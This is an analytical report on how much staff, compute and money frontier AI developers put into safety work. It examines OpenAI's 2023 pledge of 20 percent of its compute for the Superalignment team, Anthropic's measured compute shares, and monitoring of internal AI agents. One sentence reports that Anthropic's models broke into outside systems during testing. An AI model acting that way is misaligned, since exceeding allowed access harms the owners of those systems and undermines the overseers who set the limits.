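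Google DeepMind has not said how many of its staff work on safety. Olson puts its workforce at about 4,000. The 30 FTEs in the 2025 analysis would be about 0.8 percent of that, and the reader's figure of 40 would be 1 percent. Both figures count only research teams. Glass.ai's broader count of 373 included DeepMind, but the column does not say how many of those people work there.

The only figure for Meta is the estimate of 5 FTEs, and Glass.ai did not include the company. The estimate covers a single team, which Meta set up in 2025, and leaves out people elsewhere in the company who work on misuse, privacy or content moderation.

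Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Chinese developers have no comparable estimates, because neither Glass.ai nor the 2025 analysis counted their safety staff. The 2025 analysis does list a group of 10 at Peking University and several Chinese policy organisations.

In the table below, a dash means that the source gives no total for the company's staff, so a share cannot be calculated.

| Company | Safety staff | Total staff | Share | Date | Definition | Source |
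|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 | More than 11,000 | About 3.4% | March 2026 | Broad, including security and some temporary staff | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Anthropic | 119 | – | – | March 2026 | Same as above | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs | – | – | 2025 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
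| OpenAI | About 200 | – | – | May 2026 | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | Kolter, in Lopatto and Field |
| OpenAI | 15 FTEs | – | – | 2025 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | About 4,000 | About 0.8% | 2025 (total published 2026) | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*; total from Mint |
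| Meta | 5 FTEs | – | – | 2025 | Superintelligence alignment and safety team only | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | – | – | Most of 2025 | Team for preventing major harms | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Microsoft, Mistral and Chinese developers | Not covered | – | – | – | – | – |

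## How much compute goes to safety work?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published a measured figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety work. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Safety work's share of all the company's compute depends on how much of the total went to research and development.

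### Research and customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. These figures include both safety and capabilities research. Most of the remaining compute was used to serve customers. If OpenAI had given its safety teams the same share of research compute in both years, their share of the company's total compute would have fallen by about a third.

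Anthropic's accounts fit Epoch AI's estimate of 60 percent fairly well. The accounts are in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, which an American company needs before it first sells shares to the public. Working from them, Gan estimates that paying customers accounted for no more than 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 62 percent of the 2025 spending therefore went to something else.

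That remainder covers more than research, though. It can include compute for free users and for staff who use Claude for office work, as well as idle chips. In their mock-up of a disclosure, Larsen and Dean set aside 7 percent for idle compute, to cover spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. The two limits also don't prove that the share for paying customers fell, since it could have been 25 percent in both periods.

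### What the 6 and the 12 percent measure

Anthropic's figures cover 13 to 20 July 2026. The company chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to the post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). However, press reports disagree about what the company measured.

Soni reads the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Infobae, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and the Israeli business daily Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, give the same account. Ghaffary instead wrote that the 6 to 12 percent went to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News used the same description. A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* took the 12 percent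 to be the share of research compute used for AI-driven research of any kind.

Soni's version is almost certainly right, because reports in three languages agree on it. The monitoring version seems to come from confusing two of Anthropic's three measurements. Anthropic's figures on monitoring its AI agents were reported separately and count decisions and alerts, not compute. According to Infobae, the safety work in the compute figure includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

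The 6 and the 12 are therefore shares of different totals, and it makes no sense to treat them as the ends of a range. Since AI-led research is part of all research, the two figures also limit each other:

6% = a × 12% + (1 − a) × h

Here *a* is the share of research compute that AI-led work used, and *h* is the safety share of the rest. Because *h* cannot be negative, *a* is at most about one half. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. If AI-led work also used 26 percent of research compute in July, *h* would be about 3.9 percent, and AI-led research would have had three times the safety share of other research.

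Large training runs use a great deal of compute, mostly for capabilities, and staff at Anthropic may be slow to hand them over to an AI. If so, AI-led work would have a higher safety share simply because it left out the largest capabilities jobs. It is therefore too early to conclude that automation at Anthropic favours safety.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability compute. If such work took another 4 percent of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 percent to 8 percent.

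Larsen and Dean use a stricter rule, under which any compute that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. A project that mainly helped safety but also made the model somewhat more capable could count as safety work under Anthropic's definition but not under theirs. By their rule, Anthropic's safety share for the same week would probably be less than 6 percent.

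A single week may also be unusual. If safety teams use 6,000 of a company's 100,000 research chips, and the company then starts using another 50,000 for a large training run, the safety share drops from 6 to 4 percent even though the safety teams still use 6,000 chips. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would show how much they vary.

### From research compute to all compute

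Multiplying two shares converts Anthropic's figure into a share of all its compute:

safety share of all compute = safety share of research compute × research's share of all compute

If research took 73 percent of all compute, safety work's share of the total was 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4 percent. With Epoch AI's figure of 60 percent for 2025, the share is 3.6 percent.

The 4.4 percent figure is a maximum only if research used no more than 73 percent of Anthropic's compute. The company's accounts show only that paying customers used at most 27 percent, so research could have used more than 73 percent. The only firm ceiling is 6 percent, which would apply if all the compute went to research. But free users, office work and idle chips must account for some of it, so around 4 percent seems a reasonable guess.

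The calculation also combines measures that aren't directly comparable. The 73 percent describes spending from January to June, while the 6 percent describes compute use during one week in July. Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year contracts signed well in advance, according to the filing cited by Gan. Its spending can therefore include idle chips, and chips that do the same work can cost different amounts. Anthropic's compute spending was also doubling about every six months, so by July the company probably had considerably more compute than its average for the first half of the year.

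Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week that Anthropic measured. If 4.4 percent of that went to safety research, it would be about $440 million in three months, about as much as the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in 2023.

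### Monitoring grows with use

Safety experiments and monitoring both use compute to reduce risk, but different things determine how much they need. A company decides how many experiments to run. The compute for monitoring depends mostly on how much the company's models are working:

monitoring compute = inference compute × fraction checked × relative cost of a check

If a company checks everything its model writes, and each check uses 5 percent as much compute as generating the text, monitoring adds 5 percent to the company's inference compute. The company can reduce this by checking only a sample or by using a smaller model as the monitor.

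In the invented example below, customer use triples in a year while research compute stays the same.

| Use of compute | Chips at first | Chips a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Monitoring that service | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Safety research | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Capabilities research | 47,000 | 47,000 |
| **Total** | **113,000** | **239,000** |
| Safety research as a share of the total | 2.7% | 1.3% |
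| Safety research and monitoring as a share of the total | 5.3% | 5.0% |

A company that reported only the combined share would seem to have changed little, even though the share for safety research had halved. It could also announce that it had doubled its safety compute, from 6,000 to 12,000 chips, even if its safety researchers had received no more chips.

Anthropic monitors its own AI agents on a large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and Business Today reports that about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures don't measure the compute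 used for monitoring. That compute is probably not part of the 6 percent, since the reports that describe the safety work in that figure don't mention monitoring.

Whether monitoring counts toward the safety share depends on the definition. Filters that stop customers from misusing a model count under the middle definition, and monitoring a company's own agents for sabotage counts even under the narrow one. But much of this compute is simply part of operating AI systems, and it adds little to what researchers know about making the next model safe.

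Larsen and Dean avoid the problem by listing the two uses separately. They propose that companies log each monitoring job together with the work it checks. The first version of their mock-up gives 4 percent of all compute to misuse classifiers and another 4 percent to research that does not advance capabilities, so combining the two would double the safety share.

### Which safety research needs a lot of compute?

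Some safety projects cost almost nothing by a frontier developer's standards. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents did a safety research project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents spent a combined 800 hours proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

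The agents' compute cost about $18,000, which is what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure roughly every 14 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. If its safety research used $440 million of compute that quarter, that amount would have paid for almost 1,900 such projects every week. Most of the safety compute therefore presumably went to work that needed much more compute.

Theoretical research, test design and experiments on small models need little compute. Research on the newest and largest models needs more. Interpretability researchers may run a model on huge amounts of text, record what happens inside it, and then train another network to interpret the recordings. Evaluators may have an agent attempt a long task hundreds of times, because a dangerous ability that appears in one attempt out of 100 is easy to miss. To find out whether a new training method makes a frontier model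 safer, a team may have to train large models both with and without it.

Anthropic itself says that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some research depends more on human expertise, Business Today reports. Gan's model includes a simple version of this idea. If *s* is the safety share of all compute, and the speed of learning about safety is 1 when that share is 5 percent, then:

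learning speed = ½ + ½ · √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and could come, for example, from studying models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent would speed up learning by about 21 percent, and halving it would slow learning by about 15 percent. Halving the compute for capabilities research would slow that research by about 29 percent.

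These effects follow from numbers that Gan chose for the scenario and that nobody has measured. If the numbers are roughly right, a low compute share harms safety research less than one might expect. But if the most serious problems appear only in the largest models, safety research probably depends on compute more than the formula assumes.

A share also doesn't show how much compute the safety teams asked for. A team that gets everything it needs from 6 percent of research compute is better off than one that gets 10 percent and has to cancel its most important experiments. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so its safety teams probably compete for chips with colleagues who train new models or serve customers.

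### The other developers

No comparable figure seems to exist for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute each company uses for research and inference, but these totals don't show how much goes to safety.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023 and later announced a shift of 5 to 10 percent towards safety, but neither figure shows its current safety share.

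## Did OpenAI deliver the 20 percent of compute it promised?

OpenAI almost certainly did not give the promised 20 percent of its compute to the team it announced at the same time. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the promise in some other way, because it has not published how much compute the 20 percent came to or how much its safety researchers have used since.

### The pledge of July 2023

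On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) first says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later describes the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

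Human feedback was then the main way to align chatbots, but it stops working once people can no longer follow what a model is doing. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, and use it to work out how to align stronger systems. To check that they could trust this automated researcher, they would search for problems in its behaviour and internals. They would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

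The plan needed a lot of compute, especially once the automated researcher was working. Leike told an interviewer that AI researchers are easier to add than human ones because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs" (Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

Leike explained the pledge in a 2023 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said the 20 percent was a share of all the compute OpenAI could use at the time, plus everything it had on order. It was for solving the alignment problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might develop a method, and another team might use much of the compute to apply it on a large scale.

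### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far smaller than the pledge suggested. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

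The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the compute shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, Altman's firing and its aftermath can explain only part of the shortage.

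According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so the team's share of computing power may have been smaller than its share of chips. It is unclear what total these percentages are based on. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 2 percent of the new total would equal 4 percent of the original, still far below 20 percent.

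These accounts of how much compute the team received come from anonymous sources, and the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people. Staff who lose an argument over resources may also exaggerate how badly they were treated. But Fortune's sources had little to gain, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike also supported the central claim under his own name. After resigning in May 2024, he wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", although he gave no figure.

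OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in reply to his posts and said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes.

### Did the promise apply to the team?

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it had moved them into its wider research organisation (Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). This could help alignment researchers influence how OpenAI builds its models, but it also makes the pledge harder to check, because there is no longer a single team whose compute can be compared with the promise. OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but the 2023 pledge did not mention that team, so its closure is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept the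 pledge.

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the real percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also said OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. In a post the next day, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman described it as allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

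Kwon was probably right that the compute was not reserved for one team. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same long before anyone reported a shortage. But many readers understandably thought the compute was for one team, because OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence.

The move from superintelligence alignment to safety in general is harder to defend. In 2023, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The original pledge therefore covered only part of the narrow definition of safety work, while Altman's version could include everything in the broad definition. A company could meet that version with filters and monitoring that it needed for its products anyway.

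### How much compute was 20 percent?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units of work a year, and its fleet then triples every year. The table shows what share of the current fleet each version would give to alignment.

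| Version of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1, 2, 2 and then 15 units | 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 percent of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| *Whole fleet, in units* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |

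OpenAI never promised 20 percent of its current fleet every year, but the pledge is easy to read that way. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its compute. In this example, someone who believed that would expect 40 times as much compute as OpenAI would provide at 5 units a year.

Wiblin put a listener's question about this problem to Leike, who answered that people should compare the compute with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, not with its spending on capabilities. On that measure, it was far more than a threefold increase. Leike was also confident that the team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. His comparison makes sense for a researcher planning experiments, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was giving safety a higher priority. His confidence also looks misplaced, given how often OpenAI reportedly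 refused the team's requests.

If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, 1 to 2 percent in the first year would have been on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so the reports from 2024 and 2026 cannot prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. Still, early delivery is preferable for a good reason: later results may come too late to affect how companies build powerful models. When Gan modelled diverting compute from customers to safety work, the best plan under his main assumptions used relatively more of it early.

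OpenAI may also now be able to keep the literal promise with a small share of its compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about sixteenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the July 2023 total, including orders, was about as large as the fleet at the end of that year, 20 percent of it would be only 1.25 percent of the late-2025 fleet. Giving alignment that share for a year would provide the 20 units in the table. OpenAI may already have done so, but this would be a much smaller commitment than most people understood the promise to be in 2023.

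### What a checkable pledge must state

Outsiders could check a pledge like OpenAI's if it stated five things:

- The total, as a number of chips or chip-hours on a given date. OpenAI would also have had to say which orders it included.
- The period, with an amount for each year or quarter. Otherwise a company can postpone delivery until the last year and still claim to be on schedule.
- What counts as safety work, and whether this includes monitoring and product safeguards.
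- Who controls the allocation. At OpenAI, the executives who refused the team's requests also had other projects that needed chips.
- Who reports how much compute the safety researchers used, and who outside the company checks the report.

It would also help to know whether the compute will come from serving customers or from capabilities research, since taking it from research would delay stronger models.

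Whether safety monitoring counts towards OpenAI's promise depends on which wording is used. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. An addition of 20 percent makes monitoring about 17 percent of the total (20 of every 120 units). OpenAI could count all of that towards its promise under Altman's wording, but little or none under the original wording, because monitoring current models is not research on aligning superintelligence.

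No other frontier developer seems to have promised a specific share of its compute for safety. The closest comparison is Anthropic's October 2026 pledge to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The pledge raises similar problems, though the fund is not specifically for safety work. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* describe the pledge's terms.

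| What a pledge should state | OpenAI, July 2023 | Altman's version, August 2024 | Anthropic's shares, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute secured to date, amount not given | "The computing resources" | The company's shares |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | None | No schedule, and shareholders must approve the fund |
| What counts | Superintelligence alignment | All safety efforts | Public benefit, but not lobbying or political giving |
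| Who controls it | Not stated | Not stated | A fund owned by Anthropic, governance details to follow |
| Who reports | Not stated | Not stated | Not settled |

Anthropic's pledge has a clearer total and grows with the company. If Anthropic's value triples, so does the value of the 5 percent, whereas a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a developer adds more. But the fund could spend the money on many things. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told Boston 25 News that it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract".

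The board may also add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, though it does not have to, and the company had not yet announced the baseline, The National reported. The possible total also depends on how the steps are measured. If the value reaches three times the baseline and each step is half of the baseline, there have been four steps and the fund could hold 13 percent. If each step is instead a 50 percent rise from the previous one, there have been two steps and the fund could hold 9 percent.

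OpenAI later announced a shift of 5 to 10 percent towards safety, but this is also hard to check because the company has not published the starting level.

A pledge could also depend on how capable models become instead of on a date. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that companies commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The post puts GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, at 169. If a company's models improved faster than it expected, it could not put off the safety work until a fixed deadline. The company would still have to specify which compute the 25 percent refers to and let someone outside the company check.

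## How much money goes to safety, inside the companies and in grants to outsiders?

No frontier developer publishes a dollar figure for its safety spending. An estimate based on Anthropic's accounts is $210 million to $870 million for the first half of 2026, or about 1 to 5 percent of the company's operating costs. The grants that developers have announced specifically for outside safety research are much smaller, at tens of millions of dollars over several years.

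### What Anthropic's accounts contain

Anthropic filed publicly for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion.

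Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three main costs. Press reports give dollar figures for two of them. The table subtracts those two from the total, which leaves a combined figure for research and development and general administration.

| Line in the accounts | First half of 2026 | Safety costs it probably contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.38 billion | Filters and monitors that run on paying customers' requests |
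| Sales, marketing and partner fees | $3.2 billion | Few or none |
| Research, development and administration | About $11.4 billion | Safety research, evaluations, security, policy staff |
| **All operating costs** | **About $17 billion** | |

None of these lines reports safety spending separately. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted that an earlier draft of the prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research either. In that draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A November amendment added text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Press coverage of the amendment mentions no safety budget.

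Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, though many of them concern ordinary business problems. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and so played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, a company that exaggerates its safety work in press releases may understate it in a prospectus, where it is addressing shareholders who see that work as an expense.

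### Why the accounts have no safety line

American companies usually sort their operating costs by function, such as research or sales. They have to disclose a total for research and development, but not what the research was for. They report separate results only for parts of the business that top managers run as separate units, and safety research is not a business with its own revenue. Auditors also have no standard definition of safety work to check a figure against.

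Compute makes the problem worse because it is part of all three of Anthropic's main costs. In the half-year, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, which it describes as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It rents chips in bulk, often years ahead. The same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night, so the supplier's bill shows how much capacity Anthropic bought but not how the company used it.

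Anthropic also evaluates the pool as a whole by dividing its revenue by its total compute spending. This ratio rose from $0.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A chip running a safety experiment affects the ratio in the same way as an idle one, since both add cost and bring in no revenue.

Even so, the figure is missing partly by choice. Anthropic already has to track how it uses its chips so that it can separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. It also labelled safety jobs for one week in July 2026, which produced the 6 percent figure discussed earlier. It could label them for a whole quarter and multiply the chip-hours they used by the cost per chip-hour.

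### The other developers' accounts

xAI's finances are now part of SpaceX's. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's own listing document, in which the company says it can use its compute for AI products such as Grok or rent some of it to outsiders. One of those outsiders is Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month. The passage has nothing on safety. The deal also creates a trap for anyone who tries to total up the industry's spending, because SpaceX's cost of running those chips and Anthropic's rent for them pay for the same compute.

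Safety spending is even harder to determine at Alphabet and Meta. In recent annual reports, Alphabet has put the costs of its general AI models, including Google DeepMind's work, in a category for activities shared across the group, and Meta has divided its results between its social apps and its virtual-reality unit. Neither breakdown lists AI safety separately.

A large company can produce a safety figure if it chooses to, however. Facebook (now Meta) announced in September 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. Most of that spending concerned its social networks, so the figure fits only the broad definition of safety work and doesn't measure what Meta spends on making AI models safe.

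OpenAI has not published accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Zico Kolter described roughly 200 safety staff in court. Assuming each costs $1 million a year, they would cost OpenAI $200 million a year, or 0.6 percent of its 2025 costs. This estimate excludes compute used for safety because there is no figure for its share of OpenAI's compute.

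### An estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic is the one developer with both published accounts and a measured compute share. Its spending on safety can be written as:

safety spending = safety staff × cost per head + safety share of research compute × cost of research compute

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. It subtracted the cost of serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude from the total. The table uses $5.93 billion in all three cases.

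| First half of 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 119 | 190 | 400 |
| Cost per head, per year | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Staff cost for six months | $30 million | $95 million | $400 million |
| Safety share of research compute | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Compute cost for six months | $178 million | $356 million | $474 million |
| **Total** | **$208 million** | **$451 million** | **$874 million** |
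| Share of all operating costs | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Share of research, development and administration | 1.8% | 4.0% | 7.7% |

The low estimate of safety staff is Glass.ai's count. The middle estimate multiplies that count by 1.6, a factor that Kolter's testimony might imply, and the high estimate is 10 percent of an assumed staff of 4,000. For the share of compute, the middle estimate is Anthropic's own figure for the July week. The low estimate is half that figure, in case safety got an unusually large share that week or Anthropic defined safety work broadly. The high estimate adds credit for work that helped safety and capabilities equally.

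The cost per head is a guess, but the accounts put a loose ceiling on it. Subtracting $5.93 billion of compute from the $11.4 billion for research, development and administration leaves about $5.5 billion. Divided among 4,000 people, that is $2.7 million a year each, which also covers offices, lawyers and training data. An average of $2 million is therefore possible but probably too high.

Compute makes up more than half of the total in every case, and almost four fifths in the middle one. If Anthropic hired 100 more safety researchers at $1 million each a year, its six-month spending would rise by $50 million. Raising the compute share by one percentage point would cost $59 million.

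The estimate mixes definitions of safety work, since Glass.ai's staff count includes people who work on security, while the compute share covers alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The estimate also leaves out most of the computing cost of filters and monitors, which could be large, and applies data from one week in July to the previous six months.

Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half, nearly $10 billion by You's count. If safety's share of compute spending stayed the same, safety compute for those three months would also have cost more than the middle estimate for the previous six. Some of that increase could reflect higher prices rather than more experiments, because about $5 billion of the quarter's spending went to short-term compute, which Anthropic told investors usually costs more per unit.

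### Safety costs that are not spending

Some of the losses a company accepts for safety never appear as an expense. Anthropic delayed the first training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reports from the public filing. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models had broken into outside systems. The company kept paying for its chips and could use them for other work in the meantime, but it lost time against its competitors and perhaps the revenue that an earlier release would have brought in.

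Enforcing rules on customers also costs revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so these customers brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of them may have broken purely commercial terms, which have little to do with safety. But even a third of the lower figure would exceed $550 million, as much as the company may have spent on safety research over a similar period.

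A company that turned away dangerous customers and delayed risky models might therefore be giving up more for safety than one with a larger research budget. But companies can exaggerate forgone revenue even more easily than spending, since nobody can observe what the customers would have paid.

### Grants and fellowships for outside researchers

Developers also fund safety work outside their own companies. OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, part of it from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team five months later. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research set up by the British government's AI Security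 Institute.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropists financed it, but the announcement did not list their individual contributions. The fund is the clearest example of Google paying for outside safety research, but it does not yield a separate figure for Google DeepMind.

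Anthropic runs a fellows programme in which its staff mentor outsiders on a research project for some months. For its 2026 groups, it offered fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. A four-month fellowship on those terms costs about $125,000, so 100 fellows would cost $12.5 million.

Anthropic and OpenAI also give some researchers free use of their models. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, so credits with a list price of $1 million would cost it about $150,000 to provide. But the company says customers want more compute than it has. If researchers' requests displace those of paying customers, the credits cost it close to $1 million in lost revenue.

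| Programme | Amount | Date | Paid or promised | For safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million, partly from philanthropists | October 2023 | Paid at least in part | All |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $10 million, partly from Schmidt | December 2023 | Paid at least in part | All |
| Anthropic's fellows | About $125,000 each | Since 2024 | Paid | Most |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | February 2026 | Promised | All |
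| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | 2026 | Promised | Part, amount not set |
| Anthropic's money for economic research | $200 million | By October 2026 | Promised | None |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of shares | October 2026 | Promised | Not stated |

The three sums reserved for safety come to about $27.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, so Anthropic and OpenAI together had costs of about $46.7 billion that year. If the two companies had paid the whole $27.5 million in 2025, it would have been 0.06 percent of their costs, or 0.12 percent of their research spending, assuming half of their costs went on research. Including the cost of 100 fellows would raise the share of research spending to 0.17 percent. The true figure is lower, since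 other donors contributed and the money covers more than two years.

### The two large promises

Two pledges by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could greatly increase safety funding. The foundation committed $1 billion in 2026 to expand its grant-making. It had earlier announced a plan to spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. If a tenth of the $1 billion went to safety research, that would be more than three times the three safety grants combined.

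Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is potentially much larger. Observer valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at a share price of $78. At the final price of $83, reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, it would be worth about $1.09 trillion. Five percent of that is roughly $54 billion, or 120 times the middle estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety in half a year.

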